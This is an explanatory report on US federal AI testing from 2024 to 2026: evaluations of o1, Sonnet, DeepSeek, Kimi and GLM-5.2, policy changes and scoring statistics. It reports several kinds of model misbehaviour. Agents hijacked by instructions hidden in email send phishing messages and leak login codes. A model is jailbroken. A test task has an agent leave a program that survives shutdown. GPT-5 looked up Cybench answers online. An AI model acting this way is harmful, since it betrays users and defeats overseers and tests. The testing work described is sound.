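Some of Sonnet's scores changed by eight to ten points between the two reports, about as much as many of the gaps between different models. Changes in the tests probably explain part of this. In the machine learning test, for example, an attempt ended after 60 messages in the first report, but after 100 messages or two hours of tool use in the second. The first report also tested a pre-release version. Scores from the two reports are therefore hard to compare. The second report is also inconsistent about o1's score on the apprentice challenges, which is 46% in its opening summary but 36% in its results section and in NIST's own summary.

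The strongest evidence of a new ability came from Cybench, where o1 solved 18 of the 40 challenges and the best comparison models solved 14. o1 solved every challenge that any comparison model did, plus three cryptography challenges that none of them solved. Specialists from the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) read transcripts of the attempts and commented on how realistic the challenges were. Apart from cryptography, o1 was largely on par with the comparison models, according to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*.

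The testers used the same biology questions as before, and o1 seemed to match human experts only on questions about tables. But when they asked each cloning question 20 times and took the most common answer, o1 matched the experts on those too. A user could easily do the same, so a score based on one answer can underestimate what a user can get from a model.

Multiple-choice questions can also overstate a model's ability, since it may find the right answer by ruling out the others. To check this, the testers rewrote five groups of sequence questions so that the model had to supply its own answer. Most scores fell, but many of o1's wrong answers were off by only one, such as 380 instead of 379 for the length of a piece of DNA.

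In the British software tests, o1 succeeded in 24% of attempts at a task that required it to notice when a tool was faulty, against 73% for o1-preview. Since o1 was an improved successor to o1-preview, the lower score may have been due more to its trouble with calling tools than to any lack of reasoning ability. The two models did about equally well on general reasoning, with 57% for o1 and 58% for o1-preview.

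Another British task concerned losing control of a model. The agent had to leave behind a program that would keep working after the testers shut the agent down, even if an adversary tried to stop the program. o1 managed this in 11% of attempts and the upgraded Sonnet in 21%. The testers told the models to do this, so the scores do not measure whether either model would try it on its own.

### TRAINS and the international network

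The specialists who helped with o1 came from agencies that the institute had just brought together more formally. In November 2024, it set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which it chaired. Its members came from the departments of defense, energy, homeland security, and health and human services, including the NSA, CISA, the National Institutes of Health and several national laboratories. They were to share expertise and develop tests for nuclear, chemical, biological and cyber risks, threats to infrastructure, and uses of AI in conventional warfare.

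A task force like this is useful because NIST has experts on measurement but few on nuclear weapons, and weapons experts can't always tell civilian colleagues what they know. Even an ordinary test can be sensitive. The British institute, for example, decided not to publish its biology results.

The institute was also organizing partners abroad. In May 2024, ten countries and the European Union agreed to form a network of AI safety institutes. Raimondo announced plans for a meeting near San Francisco, where the American institute had recently opened an office, according to NIST's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety*. The network first met there that November, and its members tried out a joint test on Meta's Llama 3.1.

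The main purpose was to agree on measurement methods. Kelly's interviewer at CSIS gave the example of a safety scale on which Europe requires a ten and the United States only a five. Countries can set different limits and still spare companies a lot of duplicate work, as long as they all measure a ten in the same way. Most of the institutes had no power to set limits. In *Christina Knight on AI Safety Institutes and Testing Frontier AI Models* (Frazier, Knight and Patja, 2025), Knight, a former senior policy adviser at the American institute, said that only one of ten such bodies, the EU's AI Office, was a regulator.

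### Privacy and children

Neither of the two published evaluations tested privacy or harm to children. The testers did not check whether the models would reveal personal information from their training data, and they did not simulate conversations with users under 18.

The British safeguards test of Sonnet came closest to addressing child safety and privacy, with 19 requests related to suicide, self-harm or harming others and eight related to fraud and identity theft. These requests tested only whether the model would help someone who asked for something harmful, not how it treats a teenager who comes to depend on it or how Anthropic handled users' data. The o1 report had no safeguards section and included no such requests.

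Knight said the institute's early mandate focused on risks to national security and public safety: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and the use of AI to develop more AI. Kelly also distinguished the underlying models, which were the institute's concern, from applications such as AI in lending and hiring decisions, which existing regulators could oversee. By that logic, the FTC would be the main regulator of a children's chatbot.

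There is also a technical argument for this division. Knight said that testing an underlying model can't guarantee the safety of products built on it, because safety depends on who uses a product and how. That is a reason to test finished products as well, but testing the underlying model is still useful, because if it handles distressed teenagers badly, every company that uses it has to fix the same problem.

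### Objections to the voluntary approach

The institute depended on the cooperation of the companies whose models it tested. They could stop cooperating, and other developers did not have to sign up. Kelly said that companies had good reason to take part, because a serious accident could set back the whole industry. She also said that the institute could adapt quickly because it was not a regulator.

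Her interviewer then asked why the government needed its own testers if companies already wanted to be safe. Kelly answered that the stakes were high, that the government had national security expertise that companies lacked, and that developers needed a common standard instead of their separate practices. Knight added that many independent researchers could not afford the computing power for thorough tests.

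These are good reasons to have a public testing office, but they do not show that voluntary access is enough. A company has a stronger interest in avoiding a disaster that people could trace to its model than in avoiding harms that build up slowly or are hard to attribute. A company in a close race may still not want to wait for another month of tests.

Short testing periods were another problem, and the institutes largely agreed with their critics about this. They wrote that users would probably find ways the testers had missed to improve Sonnet's performance and get around its safeguards. Longer tests with more resources would have supported firmer conclusions. The institutes planned more extensive tests after release, which the agreements allowed.

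Some critics thought the quality of access mattered as much as the time. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum about the June 2024 version, argued that the British institute had probably received only shallow access and might therefore miss dangerous abilities that users would later discover. The post contrasted this with Google DeepMind, which had let outside testers turn its safety filters down or off. By the November report, the American institute had at least some deeper access. It used a non-public version of the upgraded Sonnet, trained to be helpful without refusing, to grade answers to harmful requests. The report mentions this version only as a grader and does not say the institute tested its hacking or biology skills.

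The companies also decided what to tell customers on the day of release. OpenAI mentioned in its safety report on o1 that the two institutes had tested a version of the model, but did not include their results. The government's findings became public 13 days later.

The institutes stated in both reports that the results did not indicate whether a model was "safe or appropriate for release". The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, went further in *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails*, concluding that the biology and safeguards results for Sonnet revealed "significant shortcomings" and raised alarming questions about AI safety. The safeguards results support this conclusion better than the biology results do, since doing well on questions about DNA sequences is far from making a weapon.

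The institutes' caution was reasonable because they had tested only a few abilities for a short time, and had not examined how Anthropic monitored its users or blocked accounts. But the government had no rule on how easily a model's safeguards could fail before its developer should withhold the model. Anthropic received the first findings before the release, and the decision to go ahead was the company's alone.

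## 2025: A new name, a narrower mission and tests of Chinese models

The AI Safety Institute kept its name for the first four months of President Trump's second term. On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that he would turn it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which he could do without Congress. In slides for its advisory committee that month, NIST (2025) confirmed that the center would stay inside the agency and work with its other AI programs.

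Lutnick presented the change as a break with the past. In the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained about censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. He also said that commercial AI would "remain secure to our national security standards". Writing the next day, Paulo Carvao (2025), a technology policy writer at the Harvard Kennedy School, found this language somewhat contradictory. It is also unclear which limits Lutnick meant, since the institute could not stop a release.

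### The old mission and the new one

| | AI Safety Institute, 2023 to early 2025 | CAISI, from June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Access to models | Voluntary agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI | Voluntary agreements with AI developers and evaluators |
| Tests | Biology, hacking, software and AI development, safeguards | Unclassified tests for national security risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons |
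| Guidance | Drafts on preventing misuse; standards for testing models and authenticating AI-generated content | Guidelines on the security of AI systems; help for industry with voluntary standards |
| Foreign AI | No published tests of Chinese models | Capabilities, adoption, security flaws, backdoors and foreign influence |
| Other agencies | TRAINS task force, chaired by the institute | Joint work with defense, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies |
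| Work abroad | Network of institutes, to agree on how to measure | Resisting foreign regulation of American technology; US "dominance" of international AI standards |

Developers still gave government testers access to their models by agreement, and the testers still looked for dangerous abilities in biology and hacking. The partnership with Britain also continued, and NIST later announced joint work by CAISI and the British institute.

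The largest addition to the center's mission was evaluating foreign AI. Lutnick asked the center to compare American systems with those of adversaries, track how widely people use foreign models, and look for backdoors. A backdoor is a hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger, such as a particular phrase. An ordinary test can easily miss one because the tester would have to use the trigger by chance.

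The center's work abroad also changed. Kelly had wanted countries to measure models the same way even if they set different limits. Lutnick asked the center to argue against some of those limits. The center could do both, but a foreign government may trust an American test less if the office that runs it also opposes that government's rules.

Lutnick did not mention several older tasks, such as authenticating AI-generated content and measuring whether AI can speed up AI development. He also did not name nuclear or radiological weapons, although his wording ("such as") did not exclude them.

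### Children, privacy and "demonstrable risks"

Lutnick's statement mentions neither children nor privacy. He limited the center's tests to capabilities "that may pose risks to national security". A chatbot encouraging a teenager to self-harm is a serious risk, but few people would call it a national security risk. In the next sentence, Lutnick told the center to focus on "demonstrable risks". That phrase alone would not exclude either subject, because a parent, for example, can show a regulator the messages a chatbot sent to a child.

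The change removed less than this suggests, because the institute had not published any tests of child safety or privacy. Press accounts have credited it with earlier work on CSAM, probably because of AI 800-1, its draft guide on misuse, which the Commerce Department had presented as helping to combat CSAM, among other harms. NIST's AI 100-4 covered CSAM in much more detail.

Lutnick made it harder to start federal testing of AI for harm to children, but he did not end any such testing. Under the old mission, a director could have argued that public safety included children and that the guidance on CSAM needed an accompanying test. A CAISI director would first have to explain how such a test related to national security.

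Privacy fits the new wording slightly better. Lutnick asked for guidelines on the security of AI systems, which can cover attackers who trick a model into revealing someone's data but would not cover a company that collects too much data.

### Continuity or retreat

Some supporters of federal testing were relieved. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quotes Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcoming "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". He took the focus on security flaws and model evaluations as a sign that the administration saw innovation and security as compatible, but said Congress still had to give the center enough money and authority.

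Others saw a retreat. Robertson, in *US removes 'safety' from AI Safety Institute*, described a shift from overall safety to national security risks. A month after the announcement, Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities Not Semantics*, saw the new name as a move from a vision that emphasized long-term risks and public accountability to a competing one that put innovation, speed and competitiveness first. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) took a middle position, saying the center would focus more on the potential of commercial AI but would still evaluate safety and vulnerabilities.

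Carson was largely right about the testing. In a January 2026 hearing document, the House Science Committee (2026) still described the center as a hub for technical expertise that tests the most advanced American and foreign models. Carvao's point about accountability is harder to dismiss. Lutnick made the center the industry's main point of contact in the government but gave it no similar duty to parents, consumers or others who might want to report a problem.

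### What the AI Action Plan asked for

Seven weeks later, the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) gave the center a longer list of tasks. The plan begins with the claim that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. It contains 103 recommendations, according to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), and several concern CAISI.

The center was to work with developers to evaluate frontier models for cyber risks and for risks from chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. This restored nuclear and radiological risks to the list. The center also had to assess whether foreign AI in American infrastructure creates security weaknesses or gives an adversary influence.

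The center's most unusual task was the political one of studying Chinese frontier models and, where appropriate, publishing evaluations of their "alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship". Steptoe's *National Security and the AI Action Plan* quotes this request from the White House.

The center also had to help the rest of the government. It was to publish guidelines that agencies could use to evaluate their own AI systems, and hold meetings twice a year where they could compare results. It was to work with defense and intelligence agencies to develop technical standards for high-security data centers. It also had to help bring AI into the standards and equipment of cyber incident response teams. Cybersecurity Dive mentioned "fly-away kits", sets of equipment that responders can take to an organization under attack.

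The law firm Steptoe thought the center's evaluations might eventually lead other agencies to issue regulations. The Institute for Law & AI welcomed the emphasis on standards. By July 2026, there had been some progress on most of the plan's recommendations, according to the Wilson Center. None of the center's tasks concerned children or users' privacy.

### The DeepSeek evaluation

DeepSeek, a startup in Hangzhou, China, released the open-weight reasoning model R1 in January 2025. The model's performance surprised investors so much that Nvidia suffered the largest one-day loss of any company in US stock market history, according to *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025). CAISI published its evaluation of DeepSeek's models on September 30, 2025.

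The testers compared three DeepSeek models (R1, its May 2025 update, R1-0528, and V3.1) with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. They used 19 benchmarks, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. Some were public, and the center had built others with universities and federal agencies. Ticong (2025) explains in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* that the testers ran downloaded DeepSeek weights on machines they chose instead of using the company's online service.

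In December, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* listed scores for most of these models alongside a newer Chinese one. They show the percentage of tasks each model solved:

| Benchmark | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss | DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek V3.1 | Kimi K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (hacking) | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 26.7 | 36.7 | 50.5 |
| Cybench (hacking) | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 16.7 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
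| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 25.4 | 54.8 | 56.2 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 89.8 | 90.2 | 85.5 | 87.5 | 89.0 | 89.3 |
| MMMLU (knowledge, many languages) | 87.7 | 83.8 | 77.7 | 82.7 | 82.2 | 83.2 |
| GPQA (science) | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 72.6 | 79.3 | 83.8 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 91.8 | 82.2 | 82.3 | 75.0 | 86.2 | 93.1 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 | 58.3 | 77.6 | 84.3 |

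NIST stressed that the best American model solved over 20% more software and hacking tasks than V3.1, the best DeepSeek model. This is a relative difference. On SWE-bench Verified, where models fix real faults in open-source software, Opus 4 led V3.1 by about 12 percentage points, solving 22% more tasks. On Cybench, GPT-5 led by 33.5 points, solving about 84% more.

Cheating may have skewed the Cybench comparison. NIST examined transcripts from its tests and found three cases in which GPT-5 had solved a Cybench challenge by finding the answer online, and none involving DeepSeek's R1 or R1-0528. The comparison used 40 challenges, so three wrongly credited solutions could add at most 7.5 points to GPT-5's score and cannot explain most of its lead.

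The results in science and mathematics were much closer. V3.1 beat Opus 4 on GPQA and both mathematics tests, and it beat gpt-oss on six of the eight benchmarks in the table. It was also much better than R1, which was only about seven months older. Lutnick's statement in NIST's announcement that DeepSeek was "trailing far behind" describes the hacking results better than the rest.

*New Major Study Suggests DeepSeek Still Lags Behind Top American Models* (2025), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, drew a different lesson from the same evaluation. It emphasized that DeepSeek nearly matched American models in science and mathematics and had progressed quickly despite American chip controls. The think tank concluded that Washington should widen those controls and enforce them better.

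### Cost, security and politics

DeepSeek had a reputation for being cheap, so the cost result attracted attention. The center found that GPT-5-mini cost 35% less on average than V3.1 for similar performance across 13 benchmarks. The testers matched the two models by performance, not size, according to iHLS's *Study Flags Security Gaps and CCP Alignment in Chinese DeepSeek AI Models*. This makes sense for a buyer who only cares about results. In 2026, however, the center found DeepSeek's newer V4 cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, Digital Watch reports in *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

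The security tests showed wider gaps. One set concerned agent hijacking. For example, if an AI office assistant reads its owner's email, an attacker can send a message telling it to forward the owner's passwords. The model receives both the owner's request and the attacker's instruction as text, and it may follow the attacker's.

Agents built on R1-0528, which the center judged DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely as the American frontier models to follow such instructions. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details. (Meinhardt and colleagues attribute the factor of 12 to jailbreaking, but NIST gave it for hijacking.)

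A ratio like this can look dramatic when the lower rate is tiny, so the rates themselves are more informative. R1 tried to send two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, against 4% for the American models, according to Ticong. V3.1 sent phishing emails in 48% of hijacking attempts, while the leading American model sent none, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. These differences matter to any company that wants to give an agent access to its email.

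The center also tested jailbreaking, in which a user words a request to get around a model's safeguards. With a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 responded to 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. CSIS's *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek* cites researchers at the security company Check Point who had already found criminal networks using DeepSeek to write malware that steals passwords and payment data.

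But for an open-weight model, a better jailbreaking score would offer limited protection against a determined criminal. In NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, the center acknowledged in 2026 that people who run such a model themselves can get around its safeguards, however well it resists jailbreaking prompts. The same is true of OpenAI's gpt-oss. The test is more useful to a business that wants to know how much filtering it must add before offering a model to the public.

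For the political test, the center wrote 190 open-ended questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, and asked them in English and Chinese. NIST reported that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models did. Ticong reports that V3.1 repeated such narratives in 5% of its answers in English and 12% in Chinese, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models. The weights were running outside DeepSeek's service, so a filter on the company's website cannot have caused those answers.

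The center also measured adoption of Chinese models. Downloads of DeepSeek models had risen nearly 1,000% since January, and V3.1 received 97.5 million queries in its first four weeks on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models. On Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, the center counted more modified versions of Alibaba's models than of models from Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI combined.

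Many developers' published scores differed from what the center measured, a result that deserved more attention than it received. Daily Security Review reports that the published scores on the software benchmark tended to be too high. The testers attributed the discrepancies to chance and differences in tools and budgets, among other things. For a buyer, such discrepancies are one of the best arguments for a government testing office, whichever country a developer is from.

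### Kimi K2 Thinking

In November 2025, the center evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from the Chinese startup Moonshot AI. It found that the model was the most capable from China at the time, though weaker at hacking and software engineering than GPT-5 and Opus 4, which were already several months old.

NIST called Kimi "only a modest improvement" on DeepSeek V3.1, especially in hacking and mathematics. NIST's scores only partly support this. Kimi did no better than V3.1 on Cybench, but it gained almost 14 points on CVE-Bench and about seven on each of the mathematics tests, and it beat GPT-5 on one of the mathematics tests.

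The center also asked political questions in four languages. In Chinese, Kimi agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points, roughly as many as R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model the center had tested. It agreed with 7% in English and very few in Spanish and Arabic. The center had expanded its set of questions since September, so these percentages can't be compared with the earlier DeepSeek results.

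Few people had adopted Kimi by then. A month after its release, it had a tenth as many downloads from Hugging Face as R1 had at the same point, and less than a twentieth as many as gpt-oss.

### Objections to the DeepSeek evaluation

The sharpest critic was Eric Hartford, who makes uncensored versions of open models. In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, he called the evaluation a political "hit piece" and made several complaints about its method.

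One was the choice of models. Hartford argued that the center should have included other open models, such as Meta's Llama and those of the French company Mistral, because open models generally have weaker safeguards. He overlooked that gpt-oss, one of the four American models tested, is open-weight. But he had a point about the averages, because NIST's announcement gives a single jailbreaking figure for the American models, which does not show how gpt-oss did on its own. Hartford said that gpt-oss was very easy to jailbreak. MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags* (2025) pointed out that the center also left out Grok, which is made by Elon Musk's company xAI and had produced misinformation and hateful language.

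Hartford also objected to private benchmarks because outsiders cannot check them. This is a real drawback, but keeping the questions private helps keep them out of training data. The center's mix of public and private tests seems a reasonable compromise. His complaint that the center gave no method for its cost figure was weaker, because the report explains how the testers paired V3.1 with GPT-5-mini.

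Hartford mainly argued that it matters where a model runs. People who use DeepSeek's app send their messages to servers in China. People who download the weights can keep everything on their own computer, and those who use an American hosting company have to trust that company instead. He accused NIST of blurring these cases by counting downloads while warning about national security.

OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish the weights of GPT-5 and Opus 4, so the center presumably tested those models through the companies' own services, which may include extra filters. If so, those filters may explain part of the gap in jailbreaking. That would not make the result wrong for businesses choosing between the two options, but the test would be a less direct comparison of the models.

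The evaluation clearly also had a political purpose. The White House had asked for a test of Chinese talking points but not for a similar test of American bias, and Lutnick used the results to call reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". Representative Darin LaHood, an Illinois Republican, hoped the findings would win support for a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). This political purpose does not make the measurements false, but it is a reason to check the scores before relying on the press release. The center also published results that favored DeepSeek in mathematics, which did not fit Lutnick's summary very well.

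CAISI does not seem to have answered Hartford publicly. The testers had described their findings as preliminary and limited to the conditions they tested. When CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 in 2026, NIST described how it had run the model and checked its settings, which makes that comparison easier to judge.

### Was data privacy tested?

None of the findings NIST announced about DeepSeek or Kimi came from a test of data privacy. The hijacking test came closest, because an agent that gives away its owner's login codes exposes private information. But it measured protection against outside attackers, not what DeepSeek does with users' conversations.

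Many people want to know how DeepSeek treats users' data. CSIS points out that DeepSeek's terms put the service under Chinese law and that, according to its privacy policy, it stores user data in China. The testers ran the weights separately, without using DeepSeek's service, so they could not check how the service treats that data.

Meinhardt and colleagues concluded that running a model locally or with a trusted host greatly reduces the privacy risk. They also found no verified evidence of deliberate backdoors in advanced AI systems. Hartford went further, telling readers that if they watched their network traffic while running DeepSeek, they would see no data leave the machine. That is true of a model that only answers questions, but a model connected to email and a web browser can send data out. In the hijacking test, DeepSeek's models often did so when an attacker told them to.

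## 2026: Agreements with five developers and the methods of testing

Before the Commerce Department announced new testing agreements on May 5, 2026, Anthropic's Mythos model had raised concern that AI could make cyberattacks much easier. CAISI later measured some of the ability behind that concern and included scores for Mythos Preview in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a July report on a Chinese model.

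The most informative score comes from ExploitBench, a benchmark that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built from 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. For each vulnerability, the model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. Sixteen checks measure how far it gets, from causing a crash to running code of the attacker's choice. Mythos Preview passed 57% of the checks, compared with 41% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 38% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8.

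Attackers can study a patch to find the flaw it fixes. The faster a model can turn a patch into a working attack, the less time people have to update their browsers. Mythos Preview did not lead on every test. GPT-5.5 solved 71% of 285 difficult hacking challenges and Mythos Preview solved 66%, a gap that chance could explain.

NIST did not mention Mythos when it announced the agreements, so it is unclear how much the concern contributed to them. The White House was also considering an executive order on testing models before release, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models*. Executive Order 14409 later introduced a classified threshold for hacking ability.

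### What the agreements allow

CAISI signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to those OpenAI and Anthropic had signed in 2024 and bringing the total to five developers. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the center can test their models before and after release and do research with the companies. Developers "frequently" give it versions with reduced or removed safeguards. That is deeper access than the 2024 report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet described.

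The agreements also support testing in classified settings. A realistic question about the design of a nuclear weapon may be secret, so a government expert can't type it into a company's ordinary online service. In a classified setting, the expert can ask it and judge the answer. But outsiders can't check the result, and the developer's engineers may lack the clearance to see what their model got right. Evaluators from other agencies can join the tests, and the TRAINS task force gives regular feedback.

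By May 2026, the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on leading models that developers had not released. It had published reports on only a few.

NIST also said that it had renegotiated its "previously announced partnerships" to reflect Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's instructions and the AI Action Plan. It did not name the companies, but it had announced earlier agreements only with OpenAI and Anthropic. (Nextgov/FCW instead described the three new deals as "renegotiated.") NIST did not say which terms had changed. Lutnick and the White House had both asked for more emphasis on national security and on comparing American models with foreign ones, which suggests that the changes reflect those priorities.

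The agreements gave the center more models to test and better access to them, but the arrangement remained voluntary and gave the center no new power over what developers release. Aaron Cooper of the Business Software Alliance, a software trade group, called the center the "right institutional home" for this work and praised it for bringing companies together voluntarily. NIST's announcement set no minimum testing period and did not commit the center to publishing its findings.

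### From access to report: GLM-5.2

The July assessment describes in unusual detail how the center runs a test. It covers GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Beijing company Z.ai released on June 16, 2026. The center did not need an agreement with Z.ai. Its staff downloaded the weights and ran them on the center's own cloud servers, as they had with DeepSeek's models.

The testers reached the American models through cloud services. For the capability tests, they used versions of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 without the public versions' system-level safeguards, such as separate filters that block dangerous requests. Any refusals that developers had trained into the models stayed in place, so the scores may understate what the models could do without those refusals.

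Before making any comparisons, the testers checked that they were running GLM-5.2 properly. They used a compressed version that stores numbers in 8 bits instead of 16, because Z.ai seems to use that version for its customers. Compression can make a model worse, so to rule out this and other problems, the testers repeated two benchmarks for which Z.ai had published results. They got the same scores.

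They also limited how much work a model could do on a task, counting the tokens it read and wrote with different weights:

weighted tokens = output + 0.23 × unique input + 0.02 × total input.

An agent might write 400,000 tokens and read 500,000 different ones. Because the software may resend the record of its work at every step, its total input could reach 20 million tokens. Its weighted total would then be 400,000 + 115,000 + 400,000 = 915,000, just under the one-million limit for the hacking challenges. A larger budget might have raised some scores, so each result describes a model with a particular set of tools and a particular budget.

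The table shows seven of the nine capability benchmarks. The scores are percentages, and the numbers after ± are standard errors. Doubling a standard error gives a rough 95% margin of error.

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (attacks on V8) | 21.4 ± 0.9 | not tested | 38.1 ± 1.1 | 40.7 ± 1.1 | 57.2 ± 1.1 |
| CTF-Archive (hacking challenges) | 39.3 ± 2.9 | 32 (estimate) | 48.4 ± 3.0 | 70.5 ± 2.7 | 65.6 ± 2.8 |
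| PortBench (software) | 41.7 ± 4.5 | 43.8 ± 5.4 | 60.7 ± 4.0 | 78.0 ± 2.6 | 80.1 ± 2.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 75.3 ± 2.0 | 73.6 ± 2.8 | 87.1 ± 1.5 | 81.0 ± 1.8 | 89.6 ± 1.4 |
| FrontierScience (science) | 74.5 ± 3.1 | 73.5 ± 3.1 | 79.5 ± 2.9 | 79.0 ± 2.9 | 83.0 ± 2.7 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 91.4 ± 2.0 | 90.4 ± 2.1 | 90.9 ± 2.0 | 95.5 ± 1.5 | 92.9 ± 1.8 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 98.6 ± 0.8 | 97.1 ± 1.2 | 97.1 ± 1.2 | 100.0 | 99.5 ± 0.5 |

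In the center's tests, GLM-5.2 trailed Opus 4.8 by 12 points on SWE-bench Verified, which is public, and by 19 points on PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite command-line programs in another programming language. On PortBench it was significantly worse than even the older Opus 4.6. These results don't support Z.ai's claim that GLM-5.2 was roughly between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding. The gap may be wider on PortBench because public test questions got into GLM-5.2's training data, which can't easily happen with a private test. It could also be wider because PortBench tests a somewhat different skill.

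All five models scored at least 97% on the mathematics test, so it no longer separates them. The testers used a prompt format that Z.ai recommends, and scores on the mathematics benchmarks were 5% to 10% lower without it, a larger effect than the choice among these models.

### One scale for many tests

To summarize results like these, the center borrowed a method from school examinations called item response theory. It assigns each model *i* an ability θ*ᵢ* and each task *j* a difficulty δ*ⱼ*, and assumes that the model's chance of success is

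*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ*ᵢ* − δ*ⱼ*))).

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. A computer then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results of 35 models on 15 benchmarks. On the center's charts, a lead of 400 points means ten times the odds of success. If one model solves a task half the time (odds of 1 to 1), a model 400 points stronger would solve it about 91% of the time (10 to 1). On a harder task that the weaker model solves 10% of the time, the stronger one would succeed about 53% of the time.

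On this scale, GLM-5.2 was about level with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. On the center's separate scale for hacking, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, which was four months older. The center concluded that GLM-5.2 was "probably" the most capable open-weight model at its release. The method can also estimate a score from incomplete results, as with DeepSeek V4 Pro's 32 on CTF-Archive, which is based on a subset of the challenges.

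A single scale is convenient but doesn't show what each model is good at. The formula implies that a model with more ability has a better chance on every task, but in the table Opus 4.8 beats GPT-5.5 by six points on SWE-bench Verified and loses to it by 17 on PortBench. Both gaps are probably too large to be due to chance. The center chose the method because it is simple and predicts results well, which is a fair reason to use it for following trends. For a company choosing a model for a particular job, the separate scores are more useful.

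### GLM-5.2's safeguards

For the security and safeguards tests, the center switched the American models' filters back on to match what the public gets. It tested GLM-5.2 without extra filters, as someone running the downloaded weights would use it.

One set of tests checked whether attackers could hijack an agent through text hidden in its owner's emails, calendar or documents. The testers tried 31 publicly known attacks on practice data, then ran the real test with the most effective one for each model and situation. None of the attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. The testers then used a program that keeps inventing new attacks against a particular model. GLM-5.2 resisted these for longer than the other open-weight models, but not as long as the American models with secret weights. This second test is fairly weak evidence because it covered only one malicious goal and one hiding place, with five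 runs for each model. Still, GLM-5.2 did better than DeepSeek's models did in 2025.

The misuse results were more mixed. GLM-5.2 refused most of a set of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when the testers added the best of 30 public jailbreaks. Jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed, so an attacker who got past a refusal might not have gained much. But it refused none of the ten ExploitBench tasks, which ask for a working attack without stating a malicious purpose, so the 30 requests alone would have greatly overstated how often it refuses to help with hacking.

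GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than other Chinese models. The center measured only whether a model answered and how much detail it gave, not whether the answer was correct. A wrong answer could therefore count as a safeguard failure even if it would not help anyone make a weapon.

The center finished the assessment on July 8, about three weeks after the model's release, and NIST published it on July 17. Four weeks later, on August 14, Z.ai released GLM-5.3, according to NIST's list of the center's updates. A report this quick can still help people decide whether to use an open-weight model, but it can't affect the release because the weights are already public.

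### What a margin of error covers

NIST published AI 800-3, a report on the statistics of AI tests, in February 2026. In its announcement, *New Report*, NIST says many evaluators report one accuracy figure without making clear whether they mean benchmark accuracy or generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the questions in the test, while generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the much larger set of similar questions the testers could have asked.

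Suppose a model answers 600 questions once each and gets 300 right. If the questions are a random sample from the larger set, the standard error of the score is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 600) ≈ 0.020,

or about two percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so the model's generalized accuracy is probably between 46% and 54%.

Benchmark accuracy can have a much smaller margin of error. If the model always gives the same answer to the same question, asking it the 600 questions again would produce exactly 50% again. Its score on this test would be certain, but its accuracy on other questions would be as uncertain as before.

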